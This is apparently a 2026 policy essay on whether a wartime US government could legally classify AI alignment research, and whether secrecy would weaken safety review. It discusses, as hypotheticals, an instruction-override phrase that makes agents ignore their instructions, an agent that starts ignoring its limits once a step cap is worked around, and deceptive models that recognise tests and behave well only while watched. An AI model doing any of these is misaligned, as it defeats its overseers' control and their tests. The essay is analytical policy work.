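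The 2026 findings would be a closer precedent if a laboratory discovered a phrase that made every major company's agents ignore their instructions. The laboratory could tell the other developers, keep the phrase secret while they retrained their models, and then publish it. During a war, the government would have to decide whether to tell the enemy's developers too. It would keep a cipher flaw secret so that it could read the enemy's messages, but it might want the enemy to fix a flaw in agents that help run its missile-warning network, because a criminal who found the same phrase could set off a false alarm.

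## What a government at war could lawfully classify

In wartime, the US government could easily classify an alignment method that its own scientists discovered, but it would have great difficulty classifying one that a professor discovered alone. Most work on the strongest models falls between these cases, because companies pay for it themselves but also sell to the government. Officials could try to use five main powers. No court has ruled on how any of them applies to alignment research, so lawyers have to reason from the text of the laws and from cases about newspapers, bombs and ciphers.

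### Executive classification

Presidents set the general rules for classification by executive order. Barack Obama signed the current one, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office confirmed in August that the order still defines the rules (*Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026).

An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe how disclosure would damage national security. Alignment methods could easily fit the category for scientific and technological matters relating to national security, so the requirement of government ownership or control is what mainly protects private researchers' work from classification.

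The order also bars officials from classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security". That would protect a theorem about small networks better than a method for keeping agents on task, because an official who regards controllability as a military asset will think the connection is clear. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt, but nobody can sue to enforce that rule.

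If an official cannot name an earlier date for release, the information stays secret for 10 years, or for up to 25 if the official considers it sensitive enough. A government panel hears appeals. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. An appeal is therefore little help with a technique that will be out of date in two years.

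A president could sign a new order without the ownership requirement, but would still need a statute to punish a private researcher for publishing, even during a war. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act gives the government this kind of authority over nuclear weapons information, which is "born secret" no matter who produces it. As CITP explains, anyone who communicates such information with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States commits a crime. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" break the law.

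The government did this in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. Judge Robert Warren reluctantly blocked publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

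In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article came out that autumn. Secrecy had lasted about six months, and no higher court decided whether Warren was right. Officials had seen the article in advance, partly because the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, but they get no such warning when a researcher posts a paper online.

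The act would seldom affect alignment research. A paper on training a model to refuse nuclear questions might violate it by printing the answers, even if the model had assembled them from public sources. The authors could publish the method without the answers.

### Secrecy orders in wartime

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the patent office to keep an application secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. In peacetime the order lasts a year, and the agency must justify each renewal. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a national emergency until six months after the emergency ends.

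The section does not define "at war", and Congress last declared war in 1942, so a court might have to decide whether an undeclared war counts. This may matter little in practice, since a president can declare a national emergency without waiting for Congress.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The government imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 applied to private inventors, but future orders may, since 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018 did (Federation of American Scientists, 2018).

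An inventor under a secrecy order can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation, but may not know the reason for the order. Nestor notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the current list of sensitive subjects is secret. A list from 1971 included inflatable boats and solar generators. Orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional, but few people challenge them, and an inventor may lose the chance to once the government lifts the order.

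An inventor can largely defeat this power by publishing before applying for a patent. American law lets an inventor apply up to a year after publication, and an order imposed after publication cannot undo the disclosure.

### Export controls on technical knowledge

Under the Commerce Department's rules, an engineer in California who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported it to China. The government calls this a "deemed export", and the rule could matter a great deal to AI laboratories that employ many foreign researchers.

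The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a confidential letter, as it did in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners from every country.

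The law firm found no precedent for such a broad requirement on those grounds. The department had also advised companies three times since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly objects that a customer who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the model's weights or source code, so Anthropic has arguably not released the technology.

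A company that wanted to share an alignment method could not rely on that objection, because an engineer who explains how to train a model reveals the technique. The government would still have to show that the method counted as controlled technology, but it would have a stronger case than it had against access to Fable.

The main limit is that the rules generally exclude published information and basic research intended for publication. A company could therefore exempt a method by publishing it before a letter arrived. It is less clear whether the company could publish afterwards. If officials refused to allow it, the letter would amount to a ban on speech, which the company could challenge on constitutional grounds. Congress has similarly limited the president's separate emergency powers over foreign transactions by barring their use against "informational materials".

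But lawsuits take time. An Anthropic customer sued over the June letter on 23 June, after the models had been unavailable for 11 days. The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June. It ended the directive on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. In a war, a legally doubtful letter might delay a company for months before a court ruled.

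### Contracts and security clearances

Contracts and clearances probably let the government keep the most alignment research secret with the least resistance, because the people they bind have agreed to them. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review his contract required. The court made Snepp hand over his profits even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

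Companies accept similar terms. A standard Pentagon clause bars contractors from releasing even unclassified information about their contract work without approval, unless officials have agreed that the work is fundamental research. Under the classification order, contractors and grant recipients who disclose secrets can also face penalties, including loss of access to classified information, without which an AI company could not continue its classified work.

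The government can classify more research by buying it. If it pays a company to develop an alignment method for military agents, it can satisfy the ownership requirement and classify the result. It could also buy the rights to an existing method, but that would not stop anyone who discovered the method independently from discussing it.

A company can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did, losing defence business. The Constitution also limits what the government can demand in return for money. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require health groups to adopt an official policy against prostitution as a condition of funding, because this controlled their speech outside the funded programme. A company could make a similar argument if a small contract for a supply-planning agent came with a ban on publishing any alignment research.

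### When a court could stop publication

To stop a researcher who has signed no secrecy agreement from publishing, the government may have to ask a judge for a prior restraint, an order that bans publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court treated such bans as unconstitutional except in rare cases, such as a report of when troopships would sail.

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a history of American involvement in Vietnam. The government lost, even though the war was still going on and the papers were classified. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but Judge Warren used that test in the *Progressive* case.

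Mark and Scher conclude that classifying private AI research would be a prior restraint. Courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government proved that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which only give instructions to a machine. On that view, a paper on making agents obedient would have much stronger protection than the weights of an obedient agent. Company research might also get somewhat less protection than university research.

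They wrote in September 2025 that the government lacked the kind of evidence it had about nuclear weapons, because no AI system had demonstrated comparable destruction. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 are more evidence that AI systems can be dangerous, but they do not show that publishing a method for controlling those systems would cause damage.

In wartime, a judge would probably defer more to the government's account of the danger. But an alignment paper would help the enemy only after several steps. The enemy's researchers would have to read it, reproduce the method, train a model and install it, and their army would then have to benefit from it. Any step could fail, and together they might take months. The harm would be much less direct than if a newspaper printed a troopship's sailing time and a submarine sank the ship the next morning.

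The government would have its strongest case against a paper that revealed a flaw, such as a phrase that made American military AI agents ignore their instructions. An enemy could use the phrase the day it was published, so a judge could find the threat direct and immediate without predicting how AI will develop.

Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes also works less well for an alignment method. The government could argue that soldiers might die if the enemy's systems became more dependable. The researcher could answer that withholding the method might leave the enemy with a system that escapes and harms Americans too, an argument that nobody could have made about the design of a hydrogen bomb.

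A narrower law against directly helping the enemy might survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on publication. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. But the ban covered only work coordinated with the groups, and left people free to speak independently. By that reasoning, Congress might be able to forbid American researchers to teach alignment to an enemy laboratory while leaving them free to publish.

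Researchers could also be punished after disclosing their work. The Espionage Act makes it a crime, with a maximum penalty of death, to publish or communicate defence information in wartime intending it to reach the enemy. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, and an appeals court ruled in 1945 that the act did not cover information a man had gathered from public sources. Still, a scientist who deliberately sent an unpublished control method to an enemy laboratory, even to prevent an accident, would be taking a serious risk.

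### One method found in three places

Suppose that, during a war, three teams separately discover a training method that cuts an agent's rate of unauthorised acts from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The Atomic Energy Act would not apply, and the government could issue a secrecy order only if a team had applied for a patent. The table shows how far the other powers would apply.

| Power | Government-funded laboratory | Company with defence contracts | Independent academic |
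|---|---|---|---|
| Executive classification | Strong if the government runs the laboratory or commissioned the work; doubtful for an ordinary grant | Strong for work done under a government contract; weak for the company's own research | None without government ownership or control |
| Export control | Possible for unpublished work | Possible for unpublished work, especially with foreign staff | Weak if the academic intends to publish |
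| Contracts and clearances | Strong for cleared staff; depends on the terms of a grant | Depends on what the company has signed | None |

At a nuclear weapons laboratory, an official could classify the method the same day, and the staff, who already hold clearances, would expect it. A university team with a National Science Foundation grant would be much harder to restrict. A 1985 presidential directive instructs agencies to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted unless they classify it, and a grant does not normally make the results government property. Executive Order 13526 requires grant recipients who believe their discovery needs classification to protect it and send it to an agency, which then has 30 days to decide, but a team that saw no military use for its work would not have to submit it.

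The government could probably classify the method if the company's engineers discovered it while adapting a model for submarines under a classified contract. If they discovered it while improving a commercial coding agent, the company's separate contract with the Pentagon would not give the government control over it. Many real discoveries would be harder to attribute to one project, because the same engineers might have tried the idea on both products.

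The law might not matter much at first, since the company would probably want to keep a valuable method from its competitors anyway. A dispute would be more likely if the company wanted to publish the method to improve safety. Officials could then offer to buy the method, ask for secrecy in the next contract or send a letter about export controls.

Officials could only ask the academic not to publish, as physicists asked one another in 1940. If the academic refused, officials could stop publication only with a law that Congress has not passed or a court order obtained before the paper went online. The method could therefore be secret at the weapons laboratory while anyone could read it on the academic's website.

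### Secrecy by agreement in August 2026

The Trump administration has already kept AI safety arrangements secret without formally classifying all of them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 5 August 2026) reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that officials had planned to show a draft of the testing framework to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

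Executive Order 14409 classified the government's tests of hacking ability and did not require officials to publish the rest of the framework, which they showed only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework would probably include rules on confidentiality, insider risks and nondisclosure when companies gave the government early access to their models. US allies did not know whether they could qualify for early access.

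A company that accepts such terms has no obvious reason to challenge them in court, and an outsider who has never seen them would struggle to do so. Companies also had commercial reasons to cooperate. Tucker's report described technology companies proposing ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts, and the June export letter had shown what the government might do to a company it distrusted.

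In September the White House again made an informal request, this time to keep new models from British testers. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that it wanted American officials to review the models first. These arrangements concern testing and access to models, and there is no public evidence that they cover alignment methods. But the government could use the same approach for methods, and outsiders might not find out.

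### China's state secrets law

Chinese officials face fewer legal limits. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets covers secrets in science and technology and obliges companies and citizens to protect them. Unlike the American rules, it doesn't require that the government own or control the information, and courts cannot strike it down for violating the constitution's promise of free speech. The Chinese government could therefore probably classify an independent academic's method almost as easily as a state laboratory's. The most sensitive secrets can stay classified for 30 years, or longer in special cases. A 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. In peacetime the government has nevertheless let companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights and describe their training methods in detail, but it could end that openness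 in a war without a judge's approval.

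## Does secrecy make safety research worse?

When officials lawfully keep an alignment method secret, they also keep it from people who might improve it or notice that it doesn't work. Secrecy could also lead separate teams to repeat the same work and prevent staff from hearing about hazards in the systems they run. Some good researchers can't or won't join secret projects, and those who do may find it harder to object. The loss of error-checking is probably the most serious harm for alignment, because a model that has only learned to pass its tests can look just like a safe one.

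Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, written for the officials who decide which nuclear information to classify, describes similar harms. Scientists duplicate work they have not heard about, and ideas spread more slowly between fields. Colleagues with the same clearance may be unable to discuss a problem, because each is allowed to know only what his job requires. Researchers lose some motivation when they cannot earn the respect of peers elsewhere. Reviews get weaker and recruitment gets harder. Secrecy also cost the US government and industry about $5.2 billion in fiscal year 2000, and by one estimate information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project.

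Quist supports much of this with the opinions of scientists, who have an interest in being allowed to publish. The evidence is stronger for some of these drawbacks than for others.

### Fewer people to find mistakes

Quist thinks errors that reviewers miss may be among the most harmful results of classifying science. A secret report has few readers. Some may lack the right expertise, and those who have it may be working on the project. Quist's example is the British navy, which secretly compared gun-aiming systems in 1912 and 1913, chose an inferior one and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland. Historians still argue about how much that choice mattered.

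A recent case from mathematics shows how one error can spread. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on the same construction. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and stating some assumptions more clearly.

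It is unclear whether an outside mathematician or someone at OpenAI caught the sign error. If OpenAI's staff caught it, they might have done so without publishing anything. But in a compartmented programme, the two dependent papers might have come from researchers who weren't allowed to read the proof.

Safety proposals are harder to judge than proofs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled the better one, and estimated that a human expert would match the label 77 per cent of the time. At that rate, a majority vote of three independent experts would match it 87 per cent of the time, and a vote of five would match it 92 per cent. Colleagues in one laboratory tend to share assumptions, so their extra votes would help less. The labels are also only expert opinions, so they could be wrong if the whole field is.

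A secret programme short of reviewers could not yet use AI to replace them. The best model in the study matched the labels 60 per cent of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two did about as well as a coin toss and one did worse.

Access to a system can matter as much as expertise. In 2026, outside testers with deep access found gaps in how a leading laboratory monitored its AI agents.

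### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The best measurements of how secrecy affects research come from wartime patents. From July 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and by mid-June 1945 it had issued 11,182 such orders. They covered about one application in 25, including inventions in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, so an inventor might have had to keep quiet for anywhere from less than a year to five years, depending on when they applied.

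Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effects of secrecy. He tested whether secret patents from early in the war fared worse than secret patents from later on, comparing each group with other patents from the same year and technical class. He could not rely on a direct comparison of secret and published patents, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. He also checked about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but decided not to make secret. He excluded patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

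Firms that received many secrecy orders moved out of the affected fields. Gross estimates that a firm with secrecy orders on all its wartime applications in a field was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with orders on almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60, so the policy's effects, like those of export-grade encryption, lasted long after the policy ended. Among firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap in 1946–50 was 67 points. Some of these firms may have gone on inventing without filing patents. Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research, because large firms could have switched from patents to trade secrets more easily, yet their patenting changed less.

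Secrecy also delayed other people's work, at least in part of the economy. Gross found that, among firms without government war research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, after allowing for differences between ordinary patents from the same two years. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Inventors therefore seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work, but they did not lose the ideas permanently.

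Products based on secret patents were also late. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

The orders did keep technology hidden. New words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only once the government lifted the orders in 1945.

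Gross found no effect on citations among firms that had war research contracts, or among all firms combined. Contractors could ask for permission to tell other military suppliers about a secret invention, which may be why they lost less. If the same holds for alignment, secrecy would do the least damage to large AI companies with cleared staff and the most to small firms and universities, some of which it might drive out of the field. But Gross measured how much people invented and how often others built on it, so his results can't show whether secret inventions contained more mistakes.

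Quist's best example of repeated work is from the Soviet Union. An American panel found that secrecy led scientists there to duplicate one another's research despite central planning. Duplication can be useful, though. In March and April 1939, physicists in the United States, France and the Soviet Union separately measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Their figures differed, but all implied that a chain reaction was possible. Two secret alignment teams could check each other in the same way, as long as someone had clearance to compare their results.

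### The uranium plant at Oak Ridge

During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the Army tried to tell people only what their own jobs required. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb, while a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the more common uranium-238. The plant's managers did not know how the bomb worked, and most of their staff did not know what the uranium was for.

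In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled how secrecy created a serious hazard in 1944. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the purity of their uranium, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting despite the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and, when they said they would handle the purified uranium the same way, asked whether it would explode.

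The Army had considered this danger. It knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Feynman said that in water, a hundredth of that amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby with radiation. The Army's rules had kept the Los Alamos scientists who understood the physics and the Oak Ridge staff who knew where the uranium was from sharing what they knew.

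When Feynman inspected the plant, he found many boxes in one room and more just behind the wall. Each room might have looked safe to the people working in it. The plant could solve the problem by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the liquids and keeping the boxes further apart. A colonel wanted him to give the staff these rules without the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. Oak Ridge's engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

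Feynman told this story about 30 years later, in an entertaining talk, and may have embellished it. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also says he helped Oak Ridge's engineers calculate how to store the material safely.

An army could make the same mistake with AI agents. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a model starts to ignore its limits after about 500 steps, and officials classify the discovery because an enemy could exploit it. They tell supply officers only that no job may exceed 400 steps. An officer who doesn't know the reason might split a 1,000-step job into three parts, each within the rule, and have the agent carry its memory from one part to the next. The agent would then run past 500 steps and could start to ignore its limits.

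Feynman also thought that secrecy had slowed his own staff. He took over a group of young technicians who ran punched cards through calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what the work was for, they began working at night and inventing better procedures, and finished nine problems in three months. Some of the improvement probably came from the change of manager, since his predecessor had been playing with the machines instead of supervising the group.

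### Who joins and who objects

In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission complained that many scientists stayed away because they expected to do only secret work they could not publish. Quist also cites a 1970 Defense Department report, which said that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it increasingly hard to recruit "the most brilliant and capable minds". The Vietnam War had made military research unpopular by then, so secrecy was probably not the only reason.

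Recruitment could be harder still for alignment. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, which would exclude the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies. Governments can make exceptions, and the Manhattan Project relied heavily on scientists who had recently left Germany, Austria and Italy. But many of those scientists were refugees from the enemy, and a government at war with China might be slower to trust Chinese researchers who had come to California for a job.

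Secrecy rules can also make it riskier for staff to disagree with their employer. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

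The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

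Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the evidence from the investigation. Either way, rules about sensitive information give an employer grounds for dismissal that are hard for outsiders to check. Under classification, employees who broke the rules could go to prison as well as lose their jobs. Dismissed researchers might also be unable to defend themselves in public if their defense relied on classified details.

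Secret programmes can allow some criticism, but people who can lose their clearance over a suspicion have a reason to keep their objections to themselves. At Los Alamos, the censors let staff write to their senators to complain about how the Army ran the place, and Feynman told meeting after meeting that the cabinets holding the bomb's secrets were easy to open. But he also recalled that the Army woke one of his technicians at night and questioned him under bright lights because the man's father was supposedly a communist.

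### Review inside a classified programme

The Manhattan Project compartmentalized its staff but still produced excellent results. Quist attributes this to the project employing most of the world's leading experts in the field, so information still reached the people best able to use it. The United States later maintained competition in secret by running two rival weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, whose scientists reviewed each other's designs. A Livermore physicist had the knowledge and clearance to find a flaw in a Los Alamos bomb, and a professional incentive to do so.

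A government could copy this arrangement for alignment by giving security clearances to outside testers and to researchers at several competing AI companies, and paying the researchers to attack one another's methods. However, until 1992 the weapons laboratories could also settle a disagreement by exploding a bomb underground, and alignment researchers have no comparable test for whether a model is honest.

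Even scientists who disliked secrecy thought it might be justified when war was near. In 1945, a committee advising on which Manhattan Project secrets to release wrote that there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. It expected the same policy to weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty years. A government already at war might accept harm that far in the future. Secrecy about alignment research could do harm much sooner, because an army might use a flawed method within months.

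### Published tests in training data

Publication sometimes makes safety research worse. The LessWrong essay *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* warns that a model trained on papers about testing could learn to recognise a test, and might then behave well only while researchers are watching.

Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a test catches 80 per cent of deceptive models and never fails an honest one. A model that passes then has a 2.2 per cent chance of being deceptive. If deceptive models learn to recognise the test half the time, and always behave well when they do, the test catches only 40 per cent of them. A passing model's chance of being deceptive nearly triples, to 6.3 per cent, while the developer sees only that more models are passing.

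It is unclear how much models learn about tests from papers. They might recognise a test because the situation looks artificial, in which case secrecy would help little.

The argument also applies more to the details of tests than to alignment methods. A laboratory can publish the general design of a test and keep the scenarios private, as CAISI does with some of its own tests. Developers can also remove papers about testing from their training data. Neither measure requires classification, although removing papers works only if every developer cooperates.

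Keeping a whole test secret makes its defects harder to find. R-Judge was public, so Wang, Han and colleagues could discover that its scoring rewards a program for calling everything unsafe. A classified test with the same defect might mislead officials for years. Secrecy about American spy flights similarly left voters believing in a missile gap that didn't exist.

### How secret the research is already

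AI companies already keep many of their training methods and internal test results secret. If the government classified a method that its inventors would have kept as a trade secret anyway, the number of people checking it might hardly change. It might even rise if the government brought in reviewers from rival companies.

Trade secrecy is looser than classification, though, and some of the leaks are useful. Quist cites research by Eric von Hippel, who found that engineers at competing firms sometimes help each other solve technical problems when they expect help in return and don't think the information is crucial to their employer's advantage. AI researchers also take their experience with them when they change jobs, as former OpenAI staff probably did with RLHF when they joined Anthropic. If the government had classified RLHF, a phone call about it between engineers at competing firms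 could have been a crime, and researchers might have needed official permission to use what they knew at a new company.

Companies can also change their minds about keeping research secret. A laboratory that discovers a dangerous flaw in a method it has kept to itself can warn its competitors the same day. If the method were classified, the laboratory would first have to persuade an official to allow the warning, and that official might have to consult other agencies.

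Classification would therefore have little effect on methods that a company never intended to share, and much more on those it would have published or discussed informally. It would affect academic research the most, to the extent that the law let the government restrict that research.

### When failures do not show themselves

Engineers sometimes find a flaw by reviewing a design and sometimes because the thing breaks. Suppose each of *n* reviewers independently has a chance *r* of noticing a flaw, and ordinary use reveals it with probability *s* if they all miss it. The chance that the flaw stays hidden is

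(1 − *r*)ⁿ × (1 − *s*)

The table assumes that each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw.

| Reviewers | Flaw usually shows in use (*s* = 95%) | Flaw seldom shows in use (*s* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% stay hidden | 53% stay hidden |
| 15 | 1% | 19% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

A fuel pump belongs in the middle column, where cutting the number of reviewers from 50 to 5 does little harm, because a faulty pump soon leaks. A method that teaches a model to hide its deception instead of giving it up belongs in the last column. The model would work normally and pass its tests, perhaps until it encountered a situation in which deception helped it. Losing the same 45 reviewers would leave more than half of such flaws undiscovered.

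Real reviewers are not independent, and publishing a paper doesn't guarantee that 50 experts will read it carefully. An enemy who found the flaw might exploit it without reporting it. Publication therefore achieves less than the numbers indicate, but the two columns would still differ.

Of the five drawbacks, the loss of reviewers would probably harm alignment the most. Narrow recruitment would worsen that loss, since people who cannot get a clearance cannot check secret work. Compartments come next, because an operator who has never heard of a weakness may not recognise its first signs. Repeated work mostly wastes time and money, which a government at war may have for its most urgent projects. Pressure against dissent is harder to rank, but it could matter a great deal if only one or two people have noticed a problem.

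Some alignment failures are obvious, however. If a method is supposed to keep an agent from abandoning its task and the agent abandons it anyway, the operator will soon notice. Secrecy would do less damage to research on these failures than to research on deception or on whether a model behaves well for the right reasons.

A government that classifies a method can avoid some of the harm by clearing more reviewers. In the table, 53 per cent of rarely visible flaws stay hidden with 5 cleared reviewers, compared with 19 per cent with 15. But each added reviewer might also leak the method, so officials who most fear a leak will tend to clear too few people to find its flaws.
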